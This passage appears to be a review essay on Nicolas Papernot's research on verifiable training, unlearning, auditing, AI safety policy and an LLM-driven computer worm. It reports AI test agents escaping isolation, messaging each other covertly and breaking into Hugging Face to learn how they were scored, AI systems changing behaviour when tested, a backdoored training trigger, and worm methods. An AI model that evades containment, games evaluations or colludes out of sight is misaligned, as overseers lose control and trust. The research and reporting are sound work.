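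Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a valid proof with significantly less work than the honest trainer. They borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, altering data points until the data appeared to produce the required weights.

Papernot's group replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that neither team could get one of these attacks to work, and that another required the attacker to choose how far apart the checkpoints were, which the verifier decides. But they agreed that the scheme was insecure, and their own forgeries worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation needed earlier. They traced the practical weaknesses to the tolerance, which leaves room for forgeries, and to the rule for selecting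 steps, which a forger who knows it can exploit. Nobody could rule out that the final weights offer a further shortcut. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

As with defensive distillation, the designers' 2021 evaluation was flawed because they mostly tested the attacks they had thought of. This time, though, they said which part they couldn't prove, and the group published a stronger attack than its critics had.

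### Why inspecting the finished model is not enough

In October 2021 Anvith Thudi, Hengrui Jia, Ilia Shumailov and Papernot applied the idea of a training log to machine unlearning, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Approximate unlearning methods usually aim for weights close to those the developer would get by retraining without the deleted data. The four authors objected that different datasets can lead to the same weights. A training step depends on a batch only through its average gradient, so a developer can search for another batch, without the deleted example, that has nearly the same average gradient. If the developer substitutes that batch in the log, the model appears never to have learned from the example. The developer could then claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

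Papernot and his colleagues concluded that neither the finished model nor a log of its training can prove that a person's data wasn't used to train it. An outsider can only check whether the developer ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and that algorithm must be designed to allow inspection. One example would be dividing the dataset into shards and retraining only on the shard that contained the deleted data. Tests like those of Hayes and colleagues can still expose a failed deletion, but passing them doesn't prove that the deletion worked.

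Teodora Baluta and colleagues disputed part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They found training steps that count as forgeable under the earlier method, even though no other batch gives the same result in exact arithmetic. They also found that the small errors grow as training continues. This kind of forgery therefore depends heavily on the tolerance, which is a good reason to prefer proofs that check the arithmetic exactly. Inspecting the weights alone is still not enough to prove how a model was trained.

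Privacy has a similar problem, because a differential privacy guarantee comes from the training procedure, not the finished model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box auditing cannot verify any such guarantee. Its counterexample is a training algorithm with a hidden trigger that makes it output the training data.

### A certificate for private training

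A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. With one, a developer can prove how it trained a model while keeping the model and the data secret. Shamsabadi, Tan and six colleagues, including Papernot, built such a system for differentially private training in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024).

They wanted to replace audits that attack a finished model and measure how much it leaks. Such an audit establishes only a minimum for the leakage. In one case they cite, an audit measured $\varepsilon=1.6$ for a model whose theoretical limit was 8. An auditor with that result can't tell whether a developer who claims $\varepsilon=3$ is lying.

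The usual private training method changes each step in two ways. For every example $i$ in a batch of $l$, the developer computes the gradient $g_i$, shrinks it if it is longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise to the total:

$$g=\frac{1}{l}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{l} g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The limit stops any one example from having much influence, and the noise, whose size depends on $\sigma$, hides the influence that remains. A developer who wants a more accurate model has a reason to skip either change.

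In Confidential-DPproof, the developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to the training data, which hides the data from the auditor and prevents the developer from changing it later. The developer and auditor also agree on the settings, including $C$, $\sigma$ and the number of steps.

The developer and auditor then generate the noise together. A developer who chose it alone could try many random seeds and keep the one that gave the best accuracy, while an auditor who chose it would know the noise and could learn about the data. So the developer commits to a secret random number $k$, the auditor replies with a random number $r$, and the seed is $s=k\oplus r$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 for each bit where the numbers differ and 0 elsewhere. Neither party can control the seed, and only the developer knows it.

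Finally, the developer proves that every training step used the committed data, the agreed limit and noise from this seed. The auditor learns that training satisfied the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but does not see the data, the seed or the weights at any stage.

The team's largest test took about 100 hours and certified a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.55$ for a classifier that labeled small photographs with 91% accuracy. Stopping after four hours would have given 80% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.18$. However, the proof covered only 225 steps of training a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. It did not cover the training of the much larger network that turned the photographs into useful features, which had been trained beforehand on public images. The team wrote that proving the full training of complex models would take too much computation to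 be practical in most settings. They also shuffled the data into batches, although their formula for $\varepsilon$ assumes that each batch is an independent random sample. They acknowledged the mismatch and said that fixing it would add very little computation.

The certificate is also less useful for a treaty because the auditor must take part throughout and the method leaves no proof that anyone else can check. A second country would have to trust the auditor or repeat the whole process. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) solves this with proofs of 3 to 4 kilobytes that anyone can verify in about 5 milliseconds, however long the training lasted.

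### How a valid proof can mislead

In the AI2050 interview, Papernot said that evidence from a cryptographic protocol cannot be falsified, but his later work shows that this is not enough. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), with Papernot as last author, studies developers who follow the protocol correctly but choose their training data to pass the audit. One model in the study scored over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on new data from the same source. Six of the nine published auditing schemes the paper examined were at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-DPproof. The cryptography worked in each case, but the certificate didn't mean what a regulator would take it to mean, just as Volkswagen's genuine test readings didn't show how much its cars polluted on the road.

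For accuracy and fairness, the solution is to change the order of events. The developer commits to a model, and only then does the auditor draw fresh test data. Suppose a regulator wants an error rate of at most 5%, and tests the committed model on $n$ fresh examples, passing it if the measured rate is at most $5\%+\delta$ (here $\delta$ is just a margin). The chance of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds $5\%+2\delta$ is then at most

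$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, this is less than one in a thousand. But the auditor has to keep collecting new test data, because a developer who has seen a test set can train a model to do well on it. This shifts part of the cost of testing back to the regulator.

The same solution doesn't work for Confidential-DPproof, because the developer supplies the training data. If the data includes one patient's record 20 times, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.55$ for each copy is only a guarantee of $\varepsilon=11$ for the patient. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the developer could prove there were no duplicates, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

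Papernot's group has also studied models that decline to answer when they are unsure, as he had recommended in 2018. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed that a lender could make its model artificially uncertain about certain applicants and send them into a long review without openly rejecting them. Their remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on a reference dataset, which works only if that dataset includes people like the mistreated applicants. They also considered proving the training itself, but judged existing methods feasible only for simple models.

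### How far proofs are from the largest models

Researchers have made rapid progress since then. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Their fine-tuning method changes only a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. If the same ratio held for training a model from scratch, a three-month run would take nearly 250 years to prove on the same hardware. Proofs of private training are further behind, and the largest model reported for VeriDP has 11.2 million parameters.

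Developers could instead prove that the finished model reaches a claimed score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate that does this for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using inputs the auditor chooses. The computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training, but the certificate doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it can't support claims about privacy or unlearning.

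Proving that an answer came from a particular model is much closer to practical use. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a system called FlashProve that takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process a prompt. *Sable* (2026) handles a 32-billion-parameter model but is not zero-knowledge, and Xia and colleagues list a company's report of proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second. Song points out that systems such as FlashProve prove the behaviour of a whole-number approximation of the model, which can diverge from the version customers use. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real computation, but with its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass.

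In 2026, then, a regulator could get proof of which mid-sized model produced an answer, or of how a developer trained a small model, but not yet of how a developer trained one of the largest models. Even if proofs took less computation, under a treaty they would cover only the models a country had committed to. Other countries would need another method, such as monitoring chips or data centres, to find models it trained in secret.

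### Why a developer would comply

Papernot's group has also used economics to study regulation. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct it can't fully observe. *Trustworthy ML Regulation as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2025) applies this to regulators and the companies that build models. A company knows how it trained its model and gains from accuracy, while the regulator wants privacy or fairness and has only incomplete evidence.

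Suppose a company saves $10 million by leaving out privacy protections, and the regulator catches one cheat in 20. The fine must exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. But if the regulator also wrongly fines one honest company in 100, a $200 million fine costs each honest company $2 million on average, and some will decide not to build the model. If certificates let the regulator catch 19 cheats in 20, a fine of about $10.5 million is enough.

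In an earlier paper from the group on the same tension, *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), Yaghini, Liu and colleagues modelled a company and two regulators, one for privacy and one for fairness. The regulators want penalties that enforce their rules without driving the company away. The paper's algorithm searches for outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and the researchers propose using such simulations to guide policy.

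This fits Papernot's advice to Parliament to worry less about penalties, since better evidence allows smaller ones. It also supports his claim in the AI2050 interview that certificates would reduce companies' financial risk. It is less clear who bears the cost. Producing a proof takes much more computing than checking one, so the developer pays for most of the computing. But a cost that is minor for a large company could keep a small one out of the market, and Papernot had passed on small companies' worries to the committee.

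### Aims that nobody has specified

A proof can cover only a property defined precisely enough to compute, and many of the things people want from AI are not defined that precisely. Unlearning is an example. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper and more than 30 co-authors, including Papernot, examines what policymakers hope unlearning will do. In one of its examples, a developer can remove pictures of Spider-Man from the training data, but the model may still be able to draw him from related material. The developer can instead block such pictures in the output, but what the model learned from them stays in its weights. Neither step controls what people do with the pictures they get. A developer could therefore prove that it had run an agreed unlearning algorithm, and the legislator who asked for it might still not get what they wanted.

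Papernot accepts much of this. He told AI2050 that legal definitions of privacy are very different from those in computer science, and that the two fields have developed in parallel. He wants lawyers to "adapt legal frameworks to what technology can do" and technologists to learn what people expect from the law. His project includes a survey of users to find out where the guarantees fall short. He also gave an example that a certificate could not settle. A model might predict that he likes cheese because it memorised his shopping, which would be bad, or because French people tend to like cheese, which he thought was fine unless the prediction itself should stay private. Differential privacy can limit the memorising, but it does not determine which predictions should stay private.

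Lawyers and engineers could solve part of this problem together. They could agree, for instance, that a company that receives a deletion request must retrain part of its model, and the company could then prove that it had. Fairness would be harder. When two groups default on loans at different rates, a lender's imperfect risk scores generally can't mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Engineers can design a proof for either requirement, and lawyers can say which one existing law favours. If the law favours neither, legislators have to choose one before engineers can know what to prove.

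## AI safety and existential risk: his part in Canada's safety research programme

Papernot also has some influence over which of these problems Canadian researchers are funded to study. In November 2024 the federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a research programme at CIFAR, the organisation that leads Canada's national AI strategy. A month later CIFAR appointed Papernot and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, to co-direct the programme, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*.

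### The programme and its first grants

The programme has $27 million of federal money. Papernot and Régis chair the research council that sets its priorities and decides what to fund. The council had nine other members in February 2025, so a grant is weak evidence of Papernot's own views. The institute has no regulatory authority, so it can pay for research and suggest policies but can't make a company open its models to inspection or take one off the market. The programme is also small compared with industry spending. Lowey reports that Amazon expected to invest about US$25 billion a quarter, most of it in AI, which equals the programme's whole budget roughly every two hours.

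CIFAR announced the first ten grants in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each was worth $100,000 for one year, so together they took less than 4% of the money. One went to Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that the British government commissioned. Bengio proposed to train a model to explain what people say and to check how accurate its explanations are. He eventually aims to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. Gillian Hadfield's project uses debate to improve how agents reason about human norms, and Sheila McIlraith's derives formal rules for what agents should do.

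Other grants are closer to Papernot's own work. Gauthier Gidel is adapting attacks on image classifiers to automatically find weaknesses in language models. Mijung Park is developing ways to remove problematic examples from what image generators have learned. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing a flight recorder for automated chemistry laboratories, which resembles the aviation-style error reporting that Papernot had recommended to Parliament.

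### What he means by AI safety

When CIFAR asked Papernot about his safety work, he said his group's founding motivation was to study the limitations of AI algorithms. He said it focuses particularly on how they perform "in the presence of malicious entities", and that this worst-case view helps people deploy them more responsibly. He gave machine unlearning as an example. He had applied the same worst-case standard to de-identified data.

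In February 2025 Papernot called safety "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI" and to sustaining the innovation it makes possible. Régis's reason was that people won't adopt AI they consider unsafe, and that a failure nobody anticipated will set adoption back. This is doubtful as a description of how people behave, since companies and the public adopted AI very quickly while outsiders could verify almost nothing about it. It works better as advice, because a hospital that leaks its patients' records may have to abandon a project that was otherwise going well.

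In this argument, adoption is also the goal and safety is the way to reach it. Someone who believes a future system could kill everyone might conclude that nobody should build it, however keen the public was to use it.

### What he has said about existential risk

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Papernot does not appear to have said publicly how likely he thinks this is. The closest evidence is Lowey's statement in February 2025 that the programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks "rather than the potential longer-term existential risk" from AI much more intelligent than humans. This is a reporter's account of a small programme's initial focus, and it doesn't show whether Papernot considers extinction a serious possibility or nonsense. Two months earlier, he and Régis had said in a joint answer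 that AI raises challenges "at different time horizons" and that researchers need to tackle them.

In practice the programme went beyond the near term. It used Bengio's report, which discusses loss of control over AI, as a guide to topics. The grants to Bengio and McIlraith are for work on overseeing agents, which matters to people on both sides of the argument. In August 2025 CIFAR also invited applications to a global research initiative on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

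Papernot isn't among the initial signatories listed in *Individual Signatories* by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. Most computer scientists aren't either, so his absence is very weak evidence of anything.

### How his approach differs from the warnings

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of human extinction. Both mainly fear an AI system that acts against the people in charge of it, whereas Papernot's definition of his work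 starts with malicious people.

The two concerns overlap more than this suggests. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the question into four statements. A is that people will learn to build dangerously powerful, goal-directed AI within two decades. B is that somebody will then deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic. C is that somebody will cause a catastrophe by accident, for instance because the system develops a strong goal of preserving itself. D is that existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk is then approximately

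$$P_A\,\bigl[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr]\,(1-P_D)$$

where B, C and D are each conditional on what came before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A has a probability of 50%, B and C have 20% each, and D has 80%. The risk is 3.6%. A reader who thinks C is impossible still gets 2%, because B needs only a malicious person. Papernot's approach applies directly to B, and his research on defences bears on D. It is C that separates him from Christiano and Hinton, at least in what he has published.

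The difference in time horizon has mostly disappeared. In early 2025 Lowey called existential risk "longer-term". In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Bengio has warned of extinction within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Anyone who accepts Christiano's timeline has no time to wait for the cryptographic proofs that Papernot hopes will support treaties, since nobody can yet prove how a developer trained one of the largest models.

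Papernot and Bengio also rely on different evidence. Papernot usually supports his case for a danger with a demonstration, such as breaking a defence or identifying a passenger from a tram ride. Human extinction can't be demonstrated, so Bengio has to ask readers to estimate the probabilities themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious. It drew on 96 researchers and officials, made no specific recommendations and noted that experts disagree about AI's dangers, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*. Papernot told Hemmadi that the Canadian programme would try to answer some of the report's questions.

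But Papernot's own argument from 2017 helps the case of those who warn about existential risk. If no amount of testing can establish that a system is secure, then a good record so far can't establish that a more capable system will be safe. The argument doesn't establish that a disaster is likely, either. Christiano made a related point in Toronto, saying that AI systems can detect when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Papernot's comparison with Volkswagen was about companies that cheat on tests, whereas Christiano was describing AI systems that do so without their developers' help.

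As a remedy, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $30 million, to build "non-agentic" AI that is safe by default. Papernot wants companies to prove what they say about their models. Such proofs would help with some of Bengio's fears, for instance by letting a treaty partner check which model a company is running. But nobody has defined "will not resist human control" precisely enough for a company to prove it about a model.

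### Language models and alignment

Papernot has co-written several papers on the safety of language models. *Rethinking LLM Censorship as a Security Problem* (2024) concludes that filters for forbidden content can't reliably stop people from obtaining harmful information, and that developers should treat this as a security problem.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), which he and his colleagues later published as *A False Sense of Safety* (2025), proposes a way to measure what an attacker can infer from all of a model's answers together. Developers usually check whether each answer is acceptable on its own. The paper defines information leakage as the increase in the attacker's confidence in a conclusion that the developer wants to withhold. If an attacker thought a harmful method had a 10% chance of working, and after several harmless-looking answers correctly thinks it has a 60% chance,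 the model has leaked information without giving a forbidden answer. Ordinary measures of information would count every change in the attacker's beliefs, while this one counts only greater confidence in the conclusions the developer wants to withhold.

A safe system must then keep the expected leakage below a limit $\varepsilon$ over $k$ exchanges, even for the worst-case attacker in a chosen set with different prior beliefs. The paper proves that such a limit inevitably makes the model less useful. For example, a provider that can't tell a student from a poisoner has to withhold some chemistry from both, because the same information can help either.

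The guarantee resembles differential privacy but is weaker in one respect, because it depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone must choose which prior beliefs to defend against, and an attacker with other beliefs may learn more than the limit allows. This involves some of the guessing that Papernot had criticised in de-identification.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), by Karolina Stańczak and colleagues, including Papernot and Hadfield, applies the economic idea of incomplete contracts to language models. No contract can cover every situation. When an employee meets a case that the contract doesn't mention, they rely on custom and professional norms, and a court can settle a dispute. Similarly, developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they thought of, and in cases they didn't anticipate, the model may do something they never wanted. The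 paper suggests learning from the ways societies fill such gaps, including letting more people help decide what a model should do.

The incomplete-contract argument explains well why alignment is hard, but it is less convincing as a remedy. Employees mostly share their employer's norms already, and they can lose their jobs. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of either would be for a model. The argument also raises a problem for Papernot's earlier programme. In 2020 he said that secure machine learning requires a solid understanding of legitimate model behaviour, but if the contract is always incomplete, nobody can fully specify that behaviour.

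### The 2026 worm

In June 2026 Papernot gave a keynote about computer worms at a security conference (Stanford University, 2026). A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks used. The keynote was based on *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in which Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could drive a worm that devises a different attack for each machine. Papernot was the last of the paper's six authors. They chose a small model that anybody can download and run on a single graphics processor, because public debate had concentrated on the largest models and they wanted to find out whether policymakers were right to dismiss the small ones.

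They ran a prototype worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it took control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives 73.8% instead of 70%, but that seems to be the share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had found a flaw. The worm ran on the computing power of the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network.

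The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none ran antivirus software, and all could reach one another. Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, called the research a warning sign but said that companies' monitoring and other defences could dramatically change the outcome. O'Reilly added that a worm that has to carry a large model creates unusual traffic that defenders could notice. Guan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they avoided helping criminals by leaving out features that would hide the worm.

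In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Papernot went further than the paper, saying, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this", and adding that such a system isn't currently feasible. But on the paper's web page, Guan and colleagues write that even basic division of a network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm. Their position is much closer to what Papernot said in 2018 about weighing the costs of security.

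The paper's main message to policymakers is that a company's safety controls, such as refusing dangerous requests or closing accounts, can't stop a model that runs on stolen computers, because there is no account to close. Guan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test small open models as seriously as large commercial ones. They also want the surrounding software tested, because it made a weak model dangerous in their study. They recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

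In the University of Toronto article *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot said the solutions would involve *more* open-source models of all sizes, along with transparency from the companies that build the most powerful ones. Defenders can use open models to find and repair weaknesses, and stopping publication won't remove the copies attackers already have. But this reasoning doesn't justify releasing a more capable model that criminals don't yet have. Somebody worried about extinction would weigh that release very differently, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

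The worm marks a change of emphasis. In most of Papernot's earlier work, the attacks targeted a model or its training data. Here a model carries out the attack, and the victims may have nothing to do with AI. He also spoke to the public with an urgency that his 2024 testimony lacked, and cited Hinton as an example of how academics can influence AI regulation. But he used the same method as always, building an attack to test a reassuring assumption. A human attacker still starts the worm and chooses its goal, so it belongs with B in Bengio's argument.

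### When the system itself breaks its limits

A month after the keynote, AI agents carried out a different kind of attack. OpenAI was testing agents that ran on unreleased models, using tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated. According to The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages through an internal service, and about 700 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

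Papernot doesn't appear to have published an analysis of the break-in, so this paragraph applies his method to it, and he may not agree with the result. The part of a threat model that covers what an attacker can do deals with this case quite well. A security engineer could have treated every agent as a hostile insider, assumed that the agents might cooperate, and listed everything each one could reach, including the service they used for messages. OpenAI could have done this before the test without any theory of the agents' minds.

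The attacker's knowledge is harder to deal with. Surviving an adaptive evaluation is at least some evidence that a defence is strong, because the attacker was trying to break it. But an agent that recognises a test may hold back. The good result then comes from the same system whose behaviour is in doubt, and the evaluator can't tell whether the agent is really restrained or only pretending to be.

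The largest gap concerns what the attacker wants. Papernot's cheque forger wants money, and the worm's owner wants control of a network. Nobody at OpenAI gave the agents the goal of breaking into another company, and probably nobody would have listed curiosity about the marking scheme as a possible motive. A cautious engineer can assume that the agent might want anything. This is reasonable for a test, where the developer can disconnect the machines, but it doesn't work for a product. A bank can keep a forger out, but a company that buys an agent to manage its email has to give it access to the email. The company then needs some reason to believe that the agent will use its access as intended. It can't get that from a threat model, and alignment researchers are trying to solve this problem.

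Many security researchers have accepted that they need both. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories in October, describes the break-ins as evidence for the importance of alignment and also as lapses in standard security practice. Kervin (2026) notes in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that Bengio and Hinton support the letter. The letter asks developers to disconnect models capable of hacking from the internet by default, and calls for an international body to set standards and record every containment failure. The proposed record resembles the reporting system Papernot described to Parliament in 2024. Guan and colleagues had asked for minimum standards of containment a month before the agents got out.
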